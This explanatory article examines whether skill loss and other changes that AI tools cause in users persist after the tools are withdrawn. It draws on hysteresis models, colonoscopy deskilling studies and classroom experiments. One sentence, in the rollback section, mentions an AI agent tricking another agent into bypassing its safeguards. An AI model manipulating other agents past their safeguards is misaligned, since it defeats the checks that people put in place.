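# Reversibility of AI-Induced Behavioral Change as a Criterion in Deployment Decisions

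## What it means for a change in behavior to be reversible

People who work with an AI system for months adapt to it. They may practice some skills less and others more, pick up routines, change an opinion or grow attached to a chatbot. Such a change is reversible to the extent that, once the system is gone, people come to act as they would have if they had never used it. Reversibility here describes the users, not the software. It matters because people who decide to release an AI system often count on being able to reverse that decision.

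A deployment review is an assessment that a developer, buyer or regulator makes before an AI system is released, expanded to more people, or kept in use. A company makes one before launching a companion chatbot, and a hospital makes one before buying software that marks suspicious spots on scans. Reviewers usually do more than approve or reject the system. They may allow only some users, leave a feature switched off, set a date for a second review, or set a level of errors or complaints that would end the release.

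Before a system is released, reviewers know little about its long-run effects. Tests before release tend to last weeks, while a habit or a loss of skill may take a year to show. Requiring a year of trials for every product would deny people any benefits in the meantime, and the developer would probably have replaced the product by the end. The usual alternative is to release the system to a limited group, watch what happens, and withdraw it if things go wrong. Withdrawal means taking a system or feature away from people who have been using it. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can do this for every customer in an afternoon, which makes withdrawal look like an easy and complete remedy.

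Article 3 of the EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" for measures that stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and "recall" for measures that return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. Withdrawal in the everyday sense, where users notice that the system is gone, is closer to the Act's "recall".

Withdrawing a system is a trusted fallback because it is expected to limit the total harm. If a system does harm *h* per week and reviewers withdraw it after *T* weeks, the total is *h* × *T*, and good monitoring keeps *T* small. But this total is complete only if the harm ends on the day of withdrawal. If the users stay changed, the harm continues after week *T*, and a reviewer who counted only *h* × *T* underestimated it when approving the release.

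### Rolling back a system and undoing its effects

Engineers have a well-developed idea of reversibility that concerns the system. They roll software back by restoring it to an earlier state. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, that also update themselves. It treats rollback as a procedure to test in advance. The recovery package may include the earlier configuration, the versions of the tools the agent calls, and the steps needed to restore service. If an update changed the agent's stored memory, engineers may need a snapshot of the old memory. If the agent wrote to outside systems, they may need compensating transactions, as when a shop refunds a payment it cannot cancel. Some side effects cannot be remedied, and the paper advises identifying those before switching the update on and putting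 stricter controls on them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extends the idea to dealings between agents. Two people could let their agents trade on the condition that the trade is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into bypassing its safeguards. Such a condition cannot undo a physical injury that an agent causes through a robot. The paper also notes that users who can rely on rollback have less reason to watch their agents. Similarly, a review board that relies on being able to withdraw a system has less reason to examine it carefully before release.

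Undoing an action does not always undo its effects. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes by what someone can restore or compensate afterwards, gives two examples from office software that also apply to people. When someone deletes a public message, its readers still know what was in it. Similarly, withdrawing a chatbot leaves in place whatever its users came to believe. When someone restores a file from a saved copy, a colleague's later work on that file is lost. People also learn, age and change jobs while a system is in use, so nobody would want to return them to their state on the day of release, even if that were possible. The sensible target is the state they would have reached by now without the system.

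No rollback procedure restores a person's earlier behavior, because it acts only on the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) distinguishes the "coupled human-AI system", which may be more capable than the person was before, from the decoupled human, who may be less so. Withdrawing the AI ends the coupling within a day, but the person keeps whatever changes months of use have produced.

### The residual effect

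To measure what remains, one needs a group of people who never used the system and who otherwise resemble those who did: a never-exposed group. Let *Y* be any outcome of interest, averaged over a group. The residual effect *t* weeks after withdrawal is

D(t) = Y_former(t) − Y_never(t)

where Y_former(t) is the outcome of the former users, Y_never(t) is the outcome of the never-exposed group in the same week, and both groups do without the system while the measurement takes place. When the outcome is a skill, *Y* is unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task when the AI system is not available. It could just as well be hours spent on a phone, agreement with some statement, or the number of friends a person sees in a week. The sign of D(t) therefore does not settle whether the change is good or bad. A residual effect of −8 points on a reading test is a loss, and one of −8 cigarettes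 a day is a gain. A tutoring program that teaches well should leave a positive residual effect on test scores, and nobody would wish it to fade.

Comparing users only with their own past can misstate the residual effect, D(t), because the comparison includes changes that would have happened without the AI. Suppose pupils score 60 on a reading test, work with an AI tutor for a school year, lose access to it, and then score 66 on their own. They have gained 6 points, but if pupils in the never-exposed group went from 60 to 70 over the same year, the residual effect is 66 − 70 = −4. When the two groups start level, the before-and-after change equals D(t) plus the change that would have happened anyway, here 6 = −4 + 10. The comparison can also make a tool look harmful when it had no lasting effect. If translators' unaided speed drops by 5 points over two years with an AI tool, harder texts may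 explain the whole drop, and if never-exposed translators slowed by the same 5 points, D(t) is zero.

A before-and-after comparison also misses skills that never formed. It can detect deskilling, the loss of a skill a person already had, because the person's performance falls. But if a trainee lawyer cannot draft a contract on the first day, lets an AI system do the drafting for a year, and still cannot draft one afterwards, the comparison shows no change. The gap appears only when the trainee is compared with others who spent that year drafting.

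This assumes that the two groups are comparable. People who adopt an AI tool early may already have been faster or more curious, in which case D(t) mixes the tool's effect with that earlier difference. Researchers therefore prefer to assign people to the groups at random.

The residual effect can be negative even when the system helps everyone who uses it. Suppose that never-exposed workers score 70 on some task, users score 85 with the system, and former users score 62 without it. The effect during use is 85 − 70 = +15, and the residual effect is 62 − 70 = −8. Users' scores drop by 23 points when the system is withdrawn, but 15 of those points are only the end of the help they had been getting. The other 8 are a loss that withdrawal does not reverse. A reviewer who looks only at results during use would miss this loss, and one who looks only at the drop would overestimate it almost threefold.

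A mathematical model by Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, shows how the loss stays hidden. A learner hands a share *p* of the tasks to an AI system and does the rest alone. If θ stands for the learner's own skill, θ_a for the skill of the AI, and ℓ for the loss in quality at a given skill (which shrinks as skill grows), then the average loss in the learner's output is

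(1 − p) · ℓ(θ) + p · ℓ(θ_a)

A learner's skill grows when they do tasks themselves and decays when they hand them over to AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that output can start out better than it would have been without AI and end up worse. In the formula, when the learner hands over 90 percent of the tasks, their own skill has a weight of only one tenth in the output. Output figures are therefore least informative about people's unaided performance when they rely on AI most, which is when a reviewer considering withdrawal most needs that information.

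### Hysteresis, from iron to labor markets

D(t) is a path over time, and its shape matters. Effects that outlast their cause are called hysteresis, from the Greek *hysteron*, "coming after", according to the engineering society IEEE. The physicist James Alfred Ewing described the observation that had led to the term in *On effects of retentiveness in the magnetisation of iron and steel* (1882). When he gradually loaded and then unloaded a stretched iron wire, its thermoelectric quality (how it produces a voltage from heat) lagged behind the changes in stress. On a graph, a wide area separated the loading and unloading curves, so the same load gave two different readings, depending on what had happened to the wire before. Ewing proposed to look for the same behavior in the magnetization of iron.

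Magnetized iron is a clear example of a change that outlasts its cause. A piece of iron placed in a magnetic field becomes a magnet, and when the field is removed, part of the magnetization stays, in principle for good. Removing it requires heating the iron or applying a field in the opposite direction. Physicists distinguish remanence, the magnetization left when the field is zero, from coercivity, the strength of the reverse field needed to remove it. In people, the residual effect corresponds to remanence, and the time, training or money needed to bring that effect back to zero corresponds to coercivity. A large residual effect can be easier to reverse than a small one, as when a short refresher course brings back a skill that had seemed lost.

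Economists adopted the term "hysteresis" to explain why unemployment in Western Europe rose in the 1970s and then did not come down. *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (Blanchard and Summers, 1986) considers several ways a temporary shock could cause lasting unemployment. One is that people out of work lose the chance to maintain and update their skills. Blanchard and Summers thought this effect was real but probably too weak to explain the whole pattern, and put more weight on wage bargaining. Workers who have jobs bargain for wages that protect their own jobs. After a shock puts some of them out of work, those who remain bargain only for themselves, and employment settles at the lower level. By the same logic, an unexpected boom that brings people into work also has lasting effects, so it could reverse the earlier loss.

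Under Blanchard and Summers's strict definition, unemployment shows hysteresis when its present value depends on its past values with coefficients that add up to exactly 1, so that the effect of a shock never wears off. They chose to use the word more loosely, for sums close to 1. Palley (2023), in *Broadening the application of hysteresis in economics*, objects to both the loose and the strict usage. Palley calls slow adjustment mere persistence and a sum of exactly 1 "lasting persistence", which an equal and opposite shock would still cancel. Hysteresis proper requires that reversing the shock does not restore the starting point. In two-way hysteresis, the system switches to a new regime when its cause rises above one threshold, and switches back only when the cause falls below another, lower threshold. In one-way hysteresis, the system cannot switch back.

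A firm deciding whether to enter a market is an example of the two-way variety. *Economic Hysteresis with Multiple Inputs* (Göcke, 2018) assumes a firm with a capital stock *K*, unrecoverable entry and exit costs *H* and *F*, and an interest rate *i*. The firm enters when the yearly price of its product exceeds *i*(*K* + *H*) and leaves when the price falls below *i*(*K* − *F*). With *K* = 100, *H* = 20, *F* = 10 and interest at 10 percent, it enters above 12 and leaves below 9. Uncertainty pushes these figures further apart, because waiting has value. At a price of 10, the firm may be in or out of the market, depending on past prices. If the price rises briefly to 13 and then falls to 10, a firm that entered during the rise can stay for years.

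For decisions about AI systems, the strict sense of "hysteresis" is most useful when reserved for change that persists until an opposing intervention reverses it. This separates it from change that fades slowly by itself and from change that no intervention can reverse.

### Slow fading

Many effects of use behave like a stock that fills and drains. Let *S* be the strength of a habit or the level of a skill. Each week a fraction *d* of it drains away and the week's activity adds an amount *u*:

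S(t+1) = (1 − d) · S(t) + u(t)

With a steady input, the stock settles at *u*/*d*, where inflow equals drain. If an app is the only source of a habit, withdrawing it sets *u* to zero, and (1 − *d*)^*t* of the stock at withdrawal remains after *t* weeks. With *d* = 0.1, half is gone after about 6.6 weeks and under 1 percent is left after a year.

The same equation applies to a lost skill. Former users practiced less while the system did the work, so their stock sank below that of the never-exposed group. If both groups practice equally once the system is gone, subtracting one group's equation from the other's cancels the shared input *u*, and the gap obeys D(t+1) = (1 − *d*) · D(t). When *d* = 0.1, the gap shrinks by a tenth every week with no special help. Former users have to wait for it to close and bear the loss in the meantime. That loss is finite. The weekly gaps add up to D(0)/*d*,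 or ten weeks' worth of the initial effect when *d* = 0.1. The total *h* × *T* leaves out this loss, but reviewers can add it if they have a rough idea of *d*.

How long the effect lasts depends on *d*, though. At *d* = 0.01, the half-life is 69 weeks, 59 percent of the effect remains after a year, and the effect summed over time equals a hundred weeks at its initial strength. Over a follow-up of one or two months, that is hard to distinguish from an effect that never fades. 1 − *d* is also the coefficient in Blanchard and Summers' definition. Their loose usage includes effects that end on their own, which their strict usage excludes, so a reviewer cannot treat the two usages alike.

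### Strict hysteresis

The stock model yields full recovery because it assumes that former users resume practicing. People often practice a skill only while they are good enough at it to enjoy it. Someone who sketches, plays chess or writes letters in a second language does more of it when it goes well and gives up when it becomes a struggle. The weekly input of practice then depends on the stock of skill.

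Suppose a skill has *d* = 0.1 and a person's weekly practice adds 10 points, which keeps the skill at 100. The person practices only while the skill is at 40 or above. When an AI system takes over the task, practice stops and the skill falls by a tenth each week, to 43 after eight weeks and 39 after nine. The table shows the person's skill after the AI system is withdrawn at week eight and at week nine, next to that of a never-exposed person who stays at 100.

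| Weeks after withdrawal | Skill after 8 weeks of use | D(t) | Skill after 9 weeks of use | D(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | −57 | 39 | −61 |
| 10 | 80 | −20 | 14 | −86 |
| 26 | 96 | −4 | 3 | −97 |
| 52 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |

The skill recovers fully after eight weeks of use but is eventually lost completely after nine, although the two cases look almost the same on the day of withdrawal. In the nine-week case, the skill keeps declining unless training raises it back to 40, after which the person's own practice restores the rest. Reaching 40 takes a gain of just over 1 point right after withdrawal, but more than 26 points ten weeks later. In this case, a reviewer who waits to see whether people recover on their own increases the amount of training they need.

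Palley's distinction between lasting persistence and hysteresis also matters in practice. If a skill stayed exactly where use had left it (*d* = 0), half of the training needed would produce half of the recovery, and the person would keep it. With a threshold, a course that stops just short of 40 points produces no lasting recovery.

A more general model comes from Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*. The stock *z*, between 0 and 1, is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and *s* is the share of activity that exercises it, such as making one's own diagnosis or trying out alternatives:

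dz/dt = η · s · z^γ · (1 − z) − ρ · (1 − s) · z

The constant η sets how fast ability rebuilds, and ρ sets how fast it decays. AI that supplies finished answers lowers *s*. The exponent γ is greater than 1, so people with little ability left gain disproportionately little from an hour of practice, for example because their mentors and routines have gone as well. Under that assumption, a person or firm whose ability falls below a threshold keeps losing ability even after the AI is gone and *s* is back at its old value. Battu calls this "structural hysteresis, not merely slow adjustment".

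The result depends on the assumption, since recovery is smooth when γ is below 1. With Battu's illustrative numbers (γ = 2, η = 4, ρ = 1, *s* = 0.85), the threshold is about 0.05 and the healthy state is about 0.95, so ability would have to disappear almost entirely before removing the AI failed to restore it. A threshold can therefore exist in theory and still be out of reach in ordinary use. Battu did not fit these numbers to data, however, so a real threshold could lie elsewhere.

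People can also be stuck for reasons unrelated to how skills regrow. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) presents a model in which everyone's skill climbs back toward its maximum with practice. But people copy peers who do better, and someone who gives up AI does badly at first and is tempted to return to it. If expert work without AI is worth 1, a population of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. In the simplest version of the model, a population that relies on AI goes back only when that work is worth less than ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ, unrelated to Battu's constant, compares how fast skills adapt with how fast people change their minds. At ρ = 0.4, the threshold of return is 0.29. Between 0.29 and 1, the population keeps doing what it already does, as Göcke's firm does, with eroded skill in place of the firm's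 switching cost. People feel this loss of skill when they give up AI, and it grows with the time they have used it.

This kind of hysteresis depends on the AI remaining available. If everyone loses access, Lambiotte's people relearn in full. Huang and Vishnoi's learners also recover their maximum skill if they have to do every task themselves, but while AI is available and they adjust their reliance to results, they can end up with either high skill and little reliance or low skill and total reliance. This is fairly reassuring for a reviewer considering a complete withdrawal, but worrying for one considering a partial withdrawal, where a single product disappears and its rivals stay on sale. Recovery also depends on people continuing to do the task without AI. A person who stops doing it is back in the nine-week column of the table.

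### Permanent change

A change is permanent when no feasible amount of time, training or money brings the residual effect to zero. This is Palley's one-way hysteresis, which he illustrates with metal weakened by repeated bending. It can happen in people when an opportunity expires or when they lose the capacity to relearn. In both strict hysteresis and permanent change, the gap remains after withdrawal if nobody intervenes. They differ in whether a feasible intervention could close it, which depends partly on the remedies people know. A better teaching method can therefore move a case from permanent change to strict hysteresis without any change in the people affected.

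### A navigation app

Suppose drivers have used a navigation app in their town for several years, and then the provider disables it. The rollback takes seconds. While the drivers had the app, its effect was positive, because they arrived sooner and made fewer wrong turns than drivers without it. The residual effect is how much better or worse they now find an unfamiliar address without an app than drivers from the same town who never used one. In the first week, it may well be negative.

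One driver has to cross town for work every day, now without the navigation app. With each trip the driver remembers more of the streets, and after some months finds the way as well as a neighbor who never had the app. The app's effect fades slowly in this case, and in the meantime the driver needs some patience and arrives late a few times.

Another driver used to enjoy driving to new places but now gets lost and hates it. This driver keeps to two familiar routes and never gets the practice that would restore the skill, so a year later the gap is at least as wide. This is strict hysteresis. The recovery cost is a few weekends with a map and a patient friend, which would bring back enough confidence for the driver to start exploring again.

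Suppose a third driver is too old to learn a new mental map, but could have kept one learned at thirty by using it daily, as a neighbor of the same age has done. Lessons do not help, and the residual effect is permanent. All three drivers might make the same wrong turns in the first week. To tell them apart, someone would have to test them again after some months, and once more after offering lessons to those who had not recovered.

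## Skills: what people can do after the AI is taken away

Researchers can tell such drivers apart only by testing them repeatedly after withdrawal, which they have rarely done for any skill. The worry that automation erodes skill goes back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants where a control system does the routine work while a human operator watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. Operators who only watch get little practice, so their skill fades. Yet they have to take over when conditions are unusual, which takes more skill than the routine work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a firm whose workers step in when its AI fails. In the model, the more reliable the AI is, the less often workers use their skill and the fewer chances they have to maintain it.

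Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, or noticing that an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. People can therefore lose some of the skills a job requires while keeping others, and a test that covers only the skills they kept will miss the loss.

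These pilots had learned to fly by hand early in their careers, so their errors point to deskilling. But people can also do badly without an AI system because they never acquired the skill, or because they still have it but are making less effort. Some practice may bring back a lost skill, while a skill that never formed takes a full course to learn, and a drop in effort may pass by itself within a day. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse decisions after the assistance is removed than one would have made without ever having had it. This definition covers all three cases and amounts to a negative residual effect at the moment of withdrawal.

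### Endoscopists with and without AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after working with AI. The study was about colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, which is the usual measure of a doctor's skill.

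*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced detection software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software started automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each center while the doctors got used to the software. This gave 1,443 colonoscopies, 795 before and 648 after, by 19 endoscopists who had each done more than 2,000 in their careers. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the estimate.

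Throughout those months, the same doctors went on using AI for other patients. The study therefore measured their unaided performance during part-time use, and could not show what happens after a full withdrawal or whether the doctors would have recovered. A doctor who expects AI help on some days may look less closely on others, and this habit could disappear soon after the software is withdrawn. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which would be a drop in effort and possibly not a loss of skill.

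It is also uncertain whether AI caused the drop. The comparison of before and after was not randomized, and other things changed between the two periods. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, describes the colonoscopies as randomly assigned, but randomization only determined which days in the second period used AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even on AI days in the second period, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, below the earlier 28.4. A change in the patients could have lowered the rate on both AI and non-AI days, but so could a loss of attention among doctors that the software only partly made up for.

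Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the Polish data do not include how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. With nearly twice as many examinations to do, they may have hurried. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* collects published objections, including that other measures did not fall significantly. Doctors found 0.54 adenomas per examination before and 0.43 after, a difference that could be chance, and they found as many advanced adenomas as before. This counts against a large loss of skill, though advanced adenomas were so rare (about 6 per 100 examinations) that the study could easily have missed a modest decline. The two centers with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results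 to be followed by more ordinary ones.

In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called it hypothesis-generating. They also cited research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual skills, though those skills had mostly remained intact in Casner's simulator.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did withdraw the AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again. Each aimed for at least 100 examinations per phase, and together they did 5,013. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

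| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced doctors seemed to keep part of their gain, but it disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. The doctors who had found the least at the start did few of the examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The researchers suggest that the Polish drop may have been a temporary effect that occurs while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fades after the AI is removed.

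No other study comes as close to testing full withdrawal, and its result is reassuring, but it cannot rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. For the less experienced doctors, the study had no comparison group that had never used AI. On average, 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and doctors at that stage normally improve over time. Like the pupils who gained 6 points with an AI tutor while others gained 10, they could have improved less than they would have without AI, even if their performance never fell. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues also pooled all examinations from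 the last phase, so a dip in the first few weeks would hardly show.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed endoscopists for longer but never withdrew the AI. Over three years at one center, half of the examination rooms had AI, and the study compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those with low rates stayed about level. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, and they suspect that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that the patients may have differed in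 unrecorded ways. They also concede that the same doctors worked in both kinds of rooms, which makes it hard to separate AI's immediate effect from what doctors learned by using it. Doctors may also have improved over the three years for many other reasons.

### Tests minutes after removal

Experiments with random assignment avoid most of these problems, because the control group serves as a never-exposed group for the task. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, all run online. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and half had a chatbot beside the problems, preloaded with the answers. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and Liu and colleagues used skipping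 to measure perseverance. The second experiment added an ability test at the start, and the third used reading comprehension instead of fractions. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved (AI group) | Solved (control) | Skipped (AI group) | Skipped (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions, with a test first | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
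| 3. Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The gap between the AI and control groups in Experiment 1 is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues tried to remove people who could not do fractions by excluding anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. The exclusions removed only 6 of 191 people from the AI group, compared with 43 of 163 from the control group. In Experiment 2, everyone took the qualifying test before the chatbot was available, and the gap was 6 points, down from 17 in Experiment 1.

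The evidence on perseverance is weaker. In Experiment 2, the difference in skipping was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The difference was significant in Experiment 1, but the AI group there probably had more people who found fractions hard and would have skipped more anyway. The remaining evidence comes from the reading experiment, which had 168 people.

The control group may have done better simply because it was in better practice, having just worked through 11 or 12 problems alone and seen the correct solution after each mistake. The AI group may also have been less willing to make an effort, especially since pay did not depend on correct answers. The difference is not deskilling, because people do not forget fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues measured the residual effect only at the moment of withdrawal, and they note that they do not know whether it lasts for hours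 or days.

The effect may also depend on what people ask for. In Experiment 2, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. But participants chose how to use the chatbot. The few who reported not using it solved 89 percent, well above the control group, which suggests they were more able or motivated to begin with. Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern among people who played Connect Four and Othello with an AI coach. Those who thought aloud tended to do better on a later puzzle without the coach (a correlation of +0.36), and those who asked for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). This pattern, too, may arise because better players talk to a coach differently.

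Other tests given immediately after removal found effects in different directions. In a randomized experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), former AI users did no worse than the control group in a follow-up exercise, and those with less education did slightly better. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people learning logic puzzles improved by 1.95 points without AI and by 1.32 when AI help was cheap, but this difference could well be due to chance.

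### Skills that never form

Much of the other research concerns students, who are still acquiring the skills. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. According to a summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version that gave hints written by teachers largely avoided the loss. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students with unrestricted access believed they had learned as much as their classmates, so a reviewer who relied on their opinions would have missed the problem.

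Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning at work. *Brainrot* gives their sample as 52 software engineers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that the engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant scored substantially lower on a test without it. They had finished their tasks without learning what the tasks would have taught them, but they hadn't lost any skills they already had.

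*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) points out that the exam in the Turkish study took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice. The paper covers 26,811 students in one Chinese county over 30 months. It compares the change in students' marks after they started using AI with the change over the same period among students who never used it. After six months, homework scores were up 18 percent and students finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in closed-book monthly exams were down 20 percent. Losses in the high school and college entrance exams took about two years to develop fully and reached 24 and 18 percent respectively.

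The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80 percent of AI users who finished their homework implausibly fast, apparently by letting AI do it. Users who spent as much time on homework as other students scored about as well in exams. The method assumes that without AI, users' marks would have moved in parallel with those of non-users. If students turn to AI when they are already losing interest in school, this assumption fails and some of the loss has another cause. The users also kept their AI tools, so the exams measured unaided performance during continued use, as in the Polish study. It is unknown how the students would have done a year after giving up AI.

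Relearning a skill later may not help some students, because a temporary gap can have permanent consequences if it coincides with an important exam. In China, the college entrance exam alone decides admission. A student who relearns the material after the exam has already lost the university place, or has to spend another year to try again.

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect among American college students on the mathematics platform ALEKS. Students can paste word problems into a chatbot, but not the platform's interactive graphs. After ChatGPT appeared, time spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. In supervised tests of what students remembered, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent, as one would expect if students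 were using AI to answer. The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers and is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 44 percent. The data also do not identify who used AI, so they show a change in a whole population that still has access to it.

### Follow-ups after a week or more

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, had students learn about AI and machine learning with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group remembered less, according to Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests*. This is a residual effect measured against a proper comparison group. But it concerns knowledge that was poorly learned in the first place, and a single test cannot show whether the gap was closing.

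Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it, and randomly decided who could use AI. In a test without AI right afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead and wrote somewhat better essays without help. If the lead kept shrinking at this rate, half of it would be gone after about two and a half weeks, but two measurements are too few to establish a rate.

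How students used the time they saved may explain part of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's supervised sessions, students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. The Chinese students worked at home and finished earlier instead. Contractor and Reyes also found that the gains lasted among students who had asked ChatGPT to explain things. Students who had let it write for them produced better essays with AI, but lost this advantage when the AI was taken away.

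Using AI for creative work can have a lasting effect on the variety of people's ideas even when it has no residual effect on their quality. In *When ChatGPT Is Gone* (2024), Qinghan Liu and colleagues had 61 college students do creative tasks over several days, some of them with ChatGPT, and tested everyone without it on the seventh day and again after a month. ChatGPT made its users more creative while they had it, and without it they fell back to their earlier level. But their ideas had also become more alike, and remained so. With so few students the result needs repeating, and Contractor and Reyes saw no such convergence in the essays they studied, even while students had access to AI. Still, it shows why reviewers should choose the outcome with care, since testing only the quality of the ideas would not have revealed the lasting loss of variety.

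Several longer studies have no never-exposed group, so they cannot measure a residual effect. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month study in chess clubs, where players improved by 30 percent if they could use an AI tutor at will and by 64 percent if the system decided when to help. Both groups had AI, so the study compares two tutor designs. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a session in which AI quizzed them on material before they studied it. How much they retained depended on how they practiced afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews work by Rani and colleagues (2026), who found that accuracy on new items immediately after AI use declined from week to week. Their study also had no comparison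 group without AI.

### How fast people relearn

How fast people relearn skills may matter more than how fast they lose them. In Lambiotte's model, a group that relies on AI returns to independent work only if someone who stops using it becomes good enough for others to imitate before going back to it. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold of return from 0.32 to 0.49, so the group gives up AI that is still worth almost half as much as expert work, rather than about a third. Changing how fast skills erode does not affect this threshold.

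Hardly anyone has measured relearning. Researchers would have to find a loss in former users and then test them several times alongside a never-exposed group, which takes more participants than a single test. The Polish study found a drop but did not withdraw the AI. The Norwegian study did withdraw it but found no drop, so there was no recovery to measure. If the Norwegian doctors did lose something, they regained most of it within months of ordinary work.

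*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest of the learning problems to remedy in principle, because people keep some knowledge of the task and only need to resume practicing it. An endoscopist does this automatically, since patients still need to be examined. But a student who let AI do two years of homework won't be assigned those exercises again, and new lessons assume knowledge of the old ones. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the loss in exams grew over time partly because students who had missed earlier material were less able to absorb what came next. Such a gap can widen even after the AI is gone, in which case waiting would be the wrong response.

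Institutions can also try to prevent the loss. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter on the Polish study, recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off and record doctors' results with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter, propose similar sessions for trainees. We don't yet know how many hours would be enough. The Polish doctors worked without AI on a large share of their days, and if the drop was real, that much practice did not prevent it.

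### If the tool stays available

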